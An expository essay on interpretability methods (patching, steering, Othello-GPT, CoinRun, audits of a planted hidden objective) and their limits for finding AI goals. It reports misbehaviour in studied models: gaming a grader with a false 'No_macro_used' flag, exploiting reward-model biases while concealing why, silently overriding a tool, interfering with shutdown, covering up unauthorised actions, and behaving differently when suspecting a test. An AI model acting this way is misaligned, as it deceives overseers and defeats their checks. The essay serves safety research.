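Patching copies an activation vector from one run of a network into another. Suppose a researcher runs a language model on "The capital of Japan is" and saves the vector at "Japan" from a middle layer, then runs the model on "The capital of France is" and replaces the vector at "France" in the same layer with the saved one. If the answer changes from Paris to Tokyo, something in the saved vector influenced it.

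The network itself produced the patched vector, so it is less likely to cause a breakdown than an invented one. But it carries over everything that differs between the two runs. If the second prompt had been a Japanese poem, the patch would also have carried over the language and the genre, and a change in the answer would be hard to interpret. So the two prompts should differ only in the property being studied.

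Steering adds a chosen direction d to the existing vector:

h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Steering can be more specific than patching because the direction d can stand for a single property. Concept swaps with the Jacobian lens work similarly. A large α can produce a vector unlike any the network normally has, so that the output changes because the network has stopped working properly. A sensible control is to steer by the same amount in random directions. If those have the same effect, the effect isn't specific to d.

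### Othello-GPT

The best-known case in which researchers went through all these steps is a small transformer that predicts moves in Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. So the legal moves depend on the colours of discs across the board, which a list of past moves doesn't show directly.

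Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game only as a list of squares, without a board or the rules. The move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01 percent of the time. It can't have memorised the games, because a version trained without any game that opened on square C5, a quarter of all possible games, still picked an illegal move only 0.02 percent of the time.

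Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20 percent in every layer, while probes with a hidden layer got down to 1.7 percent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that a probe with a hidden layer may have worked out the board itself rather than read it from the activations. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26 percent on an untrained copy of the network, even though those activations also carry some information about the moves, which is evidence against this. Stronger evidence came from editing the activations to change the board they represented.

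For each test, Li and colleagues picked one square and adjusted the activation vector at the latest move, by gradient descent, until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from a white disc to a black one. If Othello-GPT uses the encoded board, its predictions should now be legal on the edited board, even where they are illegal on the real one. Each illegal move among the top predictions counted as an error, as did each legal move missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, there were 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 for the predictions made before the edit. In another 1,000 tests, the edited board was one that no legal game could reach, and the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. These results are more impressive because such boards could not have appeared in training, yet the network still predicted the right moves for them.

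The edits worked best when repeated in five successive layers, although editing only one layer had some effect. In one example, the layer after the first edit turned the disc back to its original colour, since later layers could still draw on information about the real board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the encoded board to scratch paper that several layers write on and read from. One layer may be enough to read the board, but controlling it can require edits to several. If Li and colleagues had tried only one weak edit, they might have concluded that the network does not use the board.

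The linear probes failed because they were trained to detect the wrong feature. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right on up to 99.6 percent of squares, while one for the colours never got above about 75 percent. A linear probe can't convert "mine" to "black", because that requires knowing whose turn it is and reversing the answer on every other move.

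The elaborate edits were unnecessary with the right directions. Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into the player's own by adding the "mine" direction for that square at every layer, which left 0.10 errors on average. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc from the encoded board and left an average of 0.02.

Even in this tiny network, the board doesn't fully explain the predicted moves. Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which a probe could read the whole board correctly and the first at which the predicted moves were all correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. An empty square is more likely to be a legal move late in the game, so the network may have a shortcut that needs only part of the board. Editing the board in late positions still changed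 the predicted moves as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network was still using the board.

Later work has both extended and limited this result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board, which could be recovered without supervision with up to 99 percent accuracy. This is evidence that the models encode the board, but it doesn't show that they use it to choose moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a search for sequences of moves that would make a board-game model predict an illegal move. When the search succeeded, the board recovered by the probe often still showed correctly which moves were legal, so the model had apparently chosen its move without properly using that information. Training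 a model together with a board probe barely reduced its mistakes.

Othello-GPT uses the board to predict legal moves, but there is no sign, in the edits or elsewhere, that it is trying to win or pursuing any other goal. Its training games were random and contained no strategy.

### Editing a description

A natural language autoencoder can also supply the steering direction. Its second half turns a description back into an activation vector, so a researcher can change a few words in the description and use the resulting change in the vector as the direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this to test whether descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations mention things the model uses.

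They gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of the vector at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description, rebuilt a vector from each version, and took the difference Δ. They then steered the model at that one token:

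h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The double bars mean length, so α is the size of the push relative to the original vector. From α = 0.5 upwards, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common, in about equal numbers. The edit worked properly only about half the time. Some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", which suggests the push disrupted the old plan without fully replacing it.

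Replacing the whole vector with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect in Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer that earlier work had linked to planning. It may have failed in Opus because the plan is in another layer or spread over several tokens, or because the reconstruction is too inaccurate.

A more basic doubt about the rhyme is that the edited description was full of the word "mouse", so the push may just have made "mouse" more likely wherever it could fit, without changing any plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' other experiment avoids this problem. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but put a formula that rewarded even numbers in the system prompt (the background instructions that come before a conversation). The model always answered with an odd number when the formula was absent,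 but nearly always gave an even one, such as 42, when it was present, and never mentioned the reward.

According to the descriptions, even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed the reward to a penalty in five descriptions of the vector at the end of the formula, averaged the resulting directions, and steered the model with the average at that token only. They repeated this procedure ten times. The model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random direction. It always answered with a number, so the steering hadn't just broken it. The edit didn't include an instruction to say "odd", so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using to choose its answer.

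But the result is fragile. Whether Opus 4.6 gave even numbers in the first place depended on the size of the reward, small details of the prompt and tiny numerical differences in how the computer ran the model. The effect also seems impossible to reproduce through Anthropic's public service. And a push towards "penalty" might make a model more obedient in general, whatever the penalty is for. One could test this by rewarding the answer that the user asked for. If the push then made the model disobey, general obedience could not explain the effect.

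### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Researchers can check what they read from the activations against the real board in Othello and against the word the model writes in the rhyme. Nobody can directly observe some other states, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may also suspect one without writing so. This matters because developers test models in staged situations, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

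In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript and generated a description for each. A language model judged whether each description referred to being tested. A mention of "a safety evaluation context" counted, while a remark that a question was in the style of a certain exam did not. If at least one of the 50 descriptions counted, the researchers classed the transcript as showing awareness. Two of them also judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97 percent.

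The researchers couldn't compare the readings with the model's actual level of suspicion, so they changed things that should make the model more or less suspicious and checked whether the readings rose or fell to match.

The simplest change was to compare tests with real use. Of 50 transcripts of Anthropic's own staff using Claude for coding, two showed awareness of being tested, and both were conversations about designing tests. The researchers treated that 4 percent as a rough estimate of background noise. On 10 of 16 tests, more than 5 percent of transcripts showed awareness, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic reports awareness in 16 percent of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour in coding and 26 percent from a popular set of programming problems, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations on its website.

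The second manipulation was steering. The researchers subtracted the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a prompt announcing a test, and used the difference as a direction. Adding it raised the readings on all six tests, and subtracting it lowered them, even on tests where the model never voiced any suspicion. In an earlier set of nine tests, the model showed almost no awareness on six, so there was little to remove. On the other three, awareness fell steadily as the researchers steered more strongly against it.

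Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to sound more like real requests. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who wanted to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. The readings fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Each manipulation has a weakness. The verbalizer is itself a copy of Claude, so it might recognise an exam question from a vector that encodes only the wording, and report a suspicion that the model under study never had. This could explain both the comparison with real use and the effect of the rewriting. Steering avoids that problem, but if researchers add a "this is a test" direction to a vector, a good reader should report a test whether or not the model would ever get into that state by itself. Still, explaining away all three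 results would take more than one of these objections, and it is simpler to suppose that the readings follow the model's suspicion at least roughly.

More suspicion tends to produce higher readings, but nobody knows how much suspicion a given reading stands for. One reason is that a transcript counts as showing awareness if just one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. Suppose each description has one chance in a thousand of mentioning a test, independently of the others. With 50 descriptions per transcript, 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 percent of transcripts, would count as showing awareness. With 200, it would be about 18 percent, without any change in the model.

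The readings can also underestimate awareness. On the blackmail test, they showed it less often than the model's own writing did. Part of the problem is sampling, since the readings covered only fifty tokens of an answer several thousand tokens long, and the model expresses its suspicion in only a small part of that answer. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

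Calibrating the measure would require transcripts in which we already knew how strongly the model suspected a test, and no such transcripts exist. Asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test might make it consider the possibility for the first time, and it might not answer honestly. So the 26 percent on programming problems is good evidence that Claude suspects a test more often there than in ordinary conversations, but it doesn't mean that Claude was suspicious in 26 percent of cases or put the chance of a test at 26 percent.

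## What activations show about goals

A suspicion of being tested belongs to a particular conversation, so it makes sense to look for it in the activations from that conversation. But a claim that a network has a goal is about what it would do in many situations, including some it has never been in, and an activation vector comes from only one situation.

Let s be a situation, h = f(s) the activation vector it produces, and g the rest of the network, which turns h into an action. Someone who has h and the weights can calculate g(h), the action the network is about to take. Its action in another situation, s′, depends on a different vector, f(s′). If two goals call for the same action in s but different actions in s′, both are consistent with g(h), so we can't infer from the network's behaviour in s which goal it has.

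Any lasting goal must still be in the network's weights, because they stay the same from one situation to the next. Someone who fully understood the weights could work out what the network would do in s′ without running it there. Nobody understands a large network that well, so in practice people have to test the network in other situations or hope that h contains some statement of the goal.

### A coin at the end of every level

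Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game with automatically generated levels. The player starts at the left, jumps over obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, by the wall that ends the level. The network learned to play well, but when the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the network usually ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping over the obstacles.

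Suppose a researcher had tried to identify the network's goal before that test, using a thousand activation vectors from training levels. In those levels, a player who wants the coin should run right both while the coin is off the screen, which is most of the level, and once it is visible. So all thousand vectors fit both the goals "reach the coin" and "go right".

Generating matching inputs, the pictures that would put the network in the same state, wouldn't help if the generator had learned from training levels, because it would draw coins only where those levels put them. A generator without that bias might be more useful. If removing the coin from the picture could leave the vector unchanged, the later layers could not be using the coin in that state. But the vector may well encode the coin. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a feature in another CoinRun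 network that responded to coins and raised the network's estimate of its future reward. With such a network, every matching picture would have a coin in the same place as the original, and the researcher still wouldn't know whether the network was pursuing the coin or only running right. The raised estimate doesn't distinguish the two either, because a coin in these levels means that the reward is close even for a network that only ever runs right.

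Editing the activations has the same limitation if the edit doesn't make the goals conflict. For example, deleting the coin from the vector leaves a coin-seeking network with no coin in view, and in training the best response to seeing no coin was to run right.

What would separate the goals is a level in which they call for different moves:

| Level | Reach the coin | Go right | Reach the end wall |
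|---|---|---|---|
| Coin by the end wall on the right, as in training | Runs right | Runs right | Runs right |
| Coin on a platform halfway along | Goes to the platform | Runs past | Runs past |
| Mirror image, with the start on the right and the coin and end wall on the left | Runs left | Stays stuck on the right | Runs left |

Langosco and colleagues' test was like the middle row. It is evidence against the goal "reach the coin", but it doesn't distinguish running right from running to the end wall. Telling those two apart would require something like the mirror image. Each test can rule out only goals that would have led to different behavior. The network also has to stay competent in the new level. If it had started falling into pits when the coin was moved, we could have inferred little about its goal.

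Placing the coin randomly in a few percent of the training levels was enough to make the network go for the coin much more often. A few of these levels would also have been more useful to our researcher than another thousand activation vectors from ordinary levels.

### Networks with an explicit target

One can object that a network may represent its goal every time it acts. The goal would then be in h, and one good reading would be enough to find it. People often do this too. Someone walking to the station usually has the station in mind, so a mind-reader could learn their destination at any point on the way.

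*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network trained to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top right. Such a maze usually has a "decision square" where the two routes split, and until the mouse reaches it, every move is consistent with both destinations.

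About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids laid out like the maze, and Mini and colleagues found 11 that track the position of the cheese. When they raised a single activation in one of these grids, as if there were cheese at the matching spot in the maze, the mouse often went there, though this worked much better for some spots than others. So the network represents a target and uses that representation to choose moves.

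The network's activations encode the cheese's location whether or not the mouse goes to it, so someone who reads that location from a single state would still have to guess where the mouse will go. Mini and colleagues found that the choice depended on factors such as the distance between the cheese and the decision square, and they describe the network as having several goals that depend on the context. They had to run the network in many mazes to find this out.

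The objection is stronger for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, without being given the rules or a procedure for searching through moves. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, the probes' predictions at a single moment map the routes the network is about to use, many moves ahead.

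The researchers could watch these routes form over successive rounds of computation, often extending forwards from a box and backwards from a marked square until the two ends met. If a route was blocked, the network replaced it with another. When the researchers wrote in a different route by adding a probe's directions to the activations, the network tended to follow it. A single state of this network therefore contains information about much more than its next move, and the network uses that information to choose its moves.

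Reading a network's plan doesn't establish its goal, because different goals can produce the same plan. Suppose the probes show that a box will end up on the marked square in the corner. The network may have chosen that square because it is marked, or because of some other property that marked squares happened to share in training. To find out which, a researcher would have to build a level where the marked square lacks that property and another square has it, then read the plan there.

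Even so, reading plans is an improvement on watching behaviour, because the researcher can present the unusual level, read what the network is going to do, and stop it before it acts. That hardly matters in Sokoban, but it would matter a great deal for a system whose actions did damage. It also helps to some extent with the thousand vectors from CoinRun. If a network planned like this one, the researcher could read where it was heading whenever the coin was in an odd place, though someone would still have to think of putting the coin there.

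### Two audits of a planted objective

Language models provide the strongest support for the objection, because they can represent a goal in terms that people also use. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by training a model with a secret goal and asking others to find it.

The goal was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a nonexistent scientific paper. According to these documents, a team at Oxford had found 52 mistakes that all reward models make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate or lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. Further training then taught the model to exploit 47 of the mistakes and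 to conceal its reason for doing so.

The model also exploited the five it had never practised on. This is the best evidence that it had learned something like a goal, and the test works the same way as moving the coin. A model with 47 separate habits would not be expected to acquire a 48th, while one that pursued high scores would use whatever it had learned about reward models.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to its weights and training data identified the objective, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a team with a sparse autoencoder finished first. This was a success for interpretability, but it did not show how much the activations had contributed. In follow-up work by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, automated auditors succeeded with an autoencoder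 trained on the model's own training data and failed with one trained on text that lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the autoencoder may have been a complicated way to search the data for passages that revealed the objective.

Real models may have no such passages, or only very rare ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise in 2026 with a natural language autoencoder, which turns activation vectors into text. They trained it and a sparse autoencoder on generic text, without the invented documents. The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original audit. The agent could question the model under study, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Depending on the condition, it could also search that model's training data or read its activations with either tool.

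Each run ended with a written report on the root cause of the model's odd behaviour. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, marked the report against a fixed standard. To succeed, the report had to establish that the model being studied knew about reward models' mistakes as a documented phenomenon, not just list its quirks. Two of the researchers had marked 22 reports by hand and adjusted the standard until the automated marks agreed with theirs.

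According to Anthropic, the agent won between 12 and 15 percent of the time when it had natural language autoencoders but no training data. Without the autoencoders, it won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical winning run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations across the answer, and found the chocolate described as an instance of "known reward model biases". Such descriptions were most common at the token that opens the model's reply. Some included the name of the Oxford study, even when the question was a general one, such as what the model's hidden goal was.

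Natural language autoencoders also raised the success rate when agents could search all of the training data. They made no difference when agents could search only the early training text, which included the invented documents. Agents with only the early text often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. They did better than agents with all the data, which tended to assume that the problem came from later training and spent their time looking there.

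Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any condition. They had features for particular quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. That fits what Bricken and colleagues had found, since an autoencoder trained on generic text is unlikely to develop a feature for something that almost never appears in it. The natural language autoencoder can describe a rare idea by combining familiar words. It didn't help the agent find significantly more quirks, but it did help the agent connect them to a common cause.

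### Where the answer came from

These results show that h can contain a description of a goal, because a description of a single vector sometimes named the model's objective. But they don't refute the argument from CoinRun. We know the description was correct because the researchers had put the goal there and had already checked how the model behaved on the five extra mistakes.

A model could represent "this is a known bias of reward models" while writing a recipe because it was trying to exploit the bias. It could also have read about chocolate in the invented documents and be reminded of them whenever it wrote about chocolate. One could compare the finished model with a copy from after the first stage of training, which had read the documents but had not yet been rewarded for exploiting the biases. If the descriptions of both models' activations were the same, they would be evidence of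 knowledge and not of a goal.

The descriptions may also draw on knowledge stored in the verbalizer, the part that writes them, rather than on the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under study, so it had the invented paper in its own weights. It might have supplied the Oxford study from those weights when it received a vector that encoded little more than chocolate. The sparse autoencoder had no such advantage, so the comparison between the two tools is less even than it looks.

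One result counts against this explanation. The researchers trained the successful autoencoder on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model biases. The outputs of autoencoders for a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned individual quirks but never reward models. Their verbalizers had presumably learned about the Oxford study too, so if memory were enough, their outputs should have mentioned it. This suggests that the vectors at the earlier layer contained something that the later ones lacked.

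This dependence on the layer is a problem for auditors. The researchers had used the later layer for their other evaluations of these autoencoders. An auditor who did the same on a model with an unknown objective would have collected many descriptions about chocolate but no explanation. Anthropic calls the exercise a toy model of misalignment and interprets its results cautiously.

A success rate of 13 percent is more useful if the agent can try repeatedly. Ten independent attempts would include at least one success about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent at a success rate of 3 percent. The investigator would have ten reports, perhaps one or two of them right, but no answer key to show which. They would have to test each proposed objective's predictions in new situations.

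### Motives behind a single answer

Anthropic has also used these descriptions on unplanned behaviour. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, shorthand that expands into longer code, in a programming task. It used one anyway and, at the top of the script, set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. It wrote no explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and presented the variable as a trick to mislead the grader.

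The false variable is suspicious, but an innocent explanation is that the model wrote the line first, intending to follow the instruction, and then carelessly used a macro. The descriptions support the worse explanation, and the researchers could not have got that evidence from the script alone. It is less clear how much weight the descriptions deserve, because the verbalizer might have drawn the same conclusion from the script as any suspicious reader would.

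If the descriptions are right, they show that the model was trying to fool a grader in this task, which is a limited kind of goal. They don't show its goals with graders in general. It might try to deceive anyone who checks its work, or only when a task is too hard to finish honestly, or only when it expects a program to check the work. To find out, researchers would have to vary the task and the grader, much as the researchers varied the size of Opus 4.6's reward for even numbers.

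Reading a model's activations can also clear it of planning to deceive, as it did when Opus 4.6 ignored the rigged calculator's output without saying so. The model had an opportunity to misreport the result because its instructions said the output was hidden from the user, though they also told it to report results accurately. The descriptions of its activations mentioned deception only at the answer, and a plan to deceive should have shown up earlier.

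This conclusion depends partly on the researchers not finding something in one layer, using a method that misses things. It is credible because separate evidence shows that the model relied on its own answer, 491, over the tool's 492. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" that came from the tool's output. The model's failure to mention the conflict isn't a scheme, but it is still a fault, and it matters if a user relies on the tool.

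In another case from the same paper, Opus 4.6 kept answering 48 to a problem although its written calculations came to 24 every time, and it appeared more and more frustrated. The researchers already suspected that it had memorised problems with wrong answers, and they used the descriptions to trace the behaviour to its origin in the training data. If they are right, the model had no aim in answering 48, even though it seemed to be acting against its own judgement, and it would have no trouble with a similar problem it hadn't memorised.

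Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar verdict on a more alarming behaviour. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the team had investigated a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself and found that it was "just really confused". In the published investigation, the model sometimes interfered with a shutdown that would have stopped it from finishing its tasks. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda changed the instructions to make clear that the shutdown took priority, the interference stopped. A model trying to preserve itself should have kept interfering. They reached this conclusion mainly by reading what the model wrote and changing the prompt, and hardly needed its activations.

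What a model recognises is also easy to mistake for what it is trying to do. In the same interview, Nanda described his team's tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a chatbot to help with something it would normally refuse. The models still recognised that the requests were harmful, and a probe could detect this in their activations, but the jailbreaks disrupted the link between recognising harm and refusing. Because the models recognised harm both when they refused and when they helped, detecting that recognition did not show which they would do. It did show that a user had made a harmful request, so Nanda's team wants to use such probes to check requests in a way that takes little compute.

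### When an audit finds nothing

The cases so far all began with strange behaviour or a planted goal. But a developer about to release a model would like to know that it has no bad goal. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) quotes Nanda's view that interpretability may well demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden objective. An audit finds a hidden objective 15 percent of the time when there is one, and raises a false alarm for 1 percent of the other models. It will then raise 15 correct alarms and 9 false ones, so an alarm increases the chance of a hidden objective from 10 percent to about 63. It will also pass 976 models, of which 85 have a hidden objective. Passing the audit therefore lowers the chance only from 10 percent to 8.7. (The false-alarm rate is a guess, since the 12 to 15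 percent comes from a model that did have a hidden objective.)

Repeating the audit with the same tool on the same layer helps less than making independent attempts, because the repeated attempts miss the same things. Ten independent attempts would all miss a hidden objective only about 20 percent of the time. But an auditor who read only the later layer of the Haiku model could have repeated the work a hundred times without coming across reward models.

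Some goals may also be absent from the activations that auditors examine. A model that would, given the chance, copy itself to another computer probably doesn't represent that goal while correcting someone's spelling. An auditor would have to stage an opportunity for it to copy itself, and if the model detects the test, its activations may differ from those during a real opportunity. This is a harder version of the CoinRun problem, because auditors have to guess which part of the situation to change to reveal the goal.

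The tools also add difficulties. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that a model may contain some information in a form it can't put into words. For example, a model with a backdoor behaves normally until it encounters a secret trigger, and it may be unable to describe that trigger even though other methods can detect it. Confabulation makes this worse, because an auditor who has learned to ignore strange claims may ignore a true one. And if developers train a model against a tool that reads its activations, the model may learn to produce reassuring readings without becoming safer.

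Readers of Nanda's 2025 post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argued about whether anyone could prove that a model has no bad goal. Nanda had asked whether one would have to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 percent of a model to be sure of not having missed such a goal. One reader suggested that if people understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, where any deception would have to be. Another agreed in principle, but said that explanations so far had accounted for at most 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of models they covered. Even if each piece made sense individually, the pieces might not stay harmless when combined.

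Another reader thought that this asks too much, because a nearly aligned and highly capable model will either help people make its successors safer or pretend to, and the difference between the two cases will grow over time. Interpretability would then only need to show whether deception is high and rising or low and falling, which is easier than showing that there is none. This argument assumes that only these two cases are possible and that the tools can measure the kind of deception involved. Measured deception could also fall because newer models are harder to read.

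A partial remedy is to measure how often a method finds goals that people have planted. If it finds 90 percent of them, a clean result would reduce the chance of a hidden objective in the example above from 10 percent to about 1 percent. Planted goals may be easier to find than natural ones, though, because researchers train them in deliberately and know what a correct answer looks like.

### Hopes, doubts and monitors

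In 2013, Amodei expected printouts of an AI's internal state to expose its plans. He was still hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), which described an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very likely reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would use it as doctors use scans, before and after treatment. He was willing to bet strongly that such a scan would exist within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. His evidence included an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

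Amodei also argued for looking inside a model because one that is trying to deceive people will adjust its behaviour to mislead them. He compares relying on behaviour alone to asking people whether they are terrorists, which isn't useless but is obviously unreliable. Moving the coin works as a test in CoinRun because the network doesn't detect that it is being tested. A capable language model might recognise the moved coin as a test and go to it.

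By the end of 2026, a success rate of 12 to 15 percent in a toy exercise was far from reliable detection. That rate comes from an unaided AI agent without training data, and the human teams of 2025 did much better with more access, so it isn't a fair measure of everything Amodei had in mind. The goal for 2027 looks out of reach, at least for hidden objectives, but his prediction of a scan by 2030 or 2035 could still come true.

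Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, doubted that any current line of research, including interpretability, would lead to highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems. He told 80,000 Hours that guaranteeing a neural network's honesty is like guaranteeing that a particular human will never betray you. He entered the field thinking there was a small chance of understanding everything important in a model, and now sees a large chance of achieving something moderately useful. His team at Google DeepMind made much the same change in its strategy, which it set out in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

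In practice this means using several imperfect defences together. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* includes among them honeypots, which are staged opportunities that tempt a model to reveal its intentions. Honeypots work well with activation reading because they create situations where a good goal and a bad one would lead to different behaviour, and the activations may show whether the model recognised the trap.

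The evidence so far fits Nanda's position best, though it leaves open how much reliability is enough.

In October 2026, Yudkowsky insisted that people who say they can read a model should be able to predict what it will do. This standard is strict but right for goals, because a claim about a model's goal is a claim about what it will do in situations that haven't happened yet. Researchers have met the standard in small networks. When they edited the board represented in Othello-GPT's activations, the model made the moves they predicted, even when no real game could have produced that board.

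Readings of large models have mostly not met Yudkowsky's demand for predictions about a model's future. When Karvonen, Ong and colleagues asked Claude to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour, none of the three reading tools they gave it improved its predictions. The explanations of the macro and the calculator came after the event. The best counterexample is the model that answered in Russian. Researchers used its readings to predict a particular fault in the training data before they found it, though this was a prediction about the model's past.

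Anthropic's priorities have moved closer to the doubters' view. Its interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand networks' mechanisms fully, but it now puts more effort into work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

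Lindsey argues that as written reasoning becomes less informative, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations. Monitoring is easier than auditing because it only requires detecting whether something looks wrong in the present situation, not establishing what the model would do in every situation. A monitor can also check again at the next token. Even one that misses most bad intentions can catch some that would otherwise go unnoticed, provided it seldom raises a false alarm.

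The team also investigates incidents, and reading single states suits this work better than it suits finding goals. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The situation is already fixed, and the investigators know which tokens to read. To find out whether the model would do the same again under other circumstances, they have to recreate the incident and change it.
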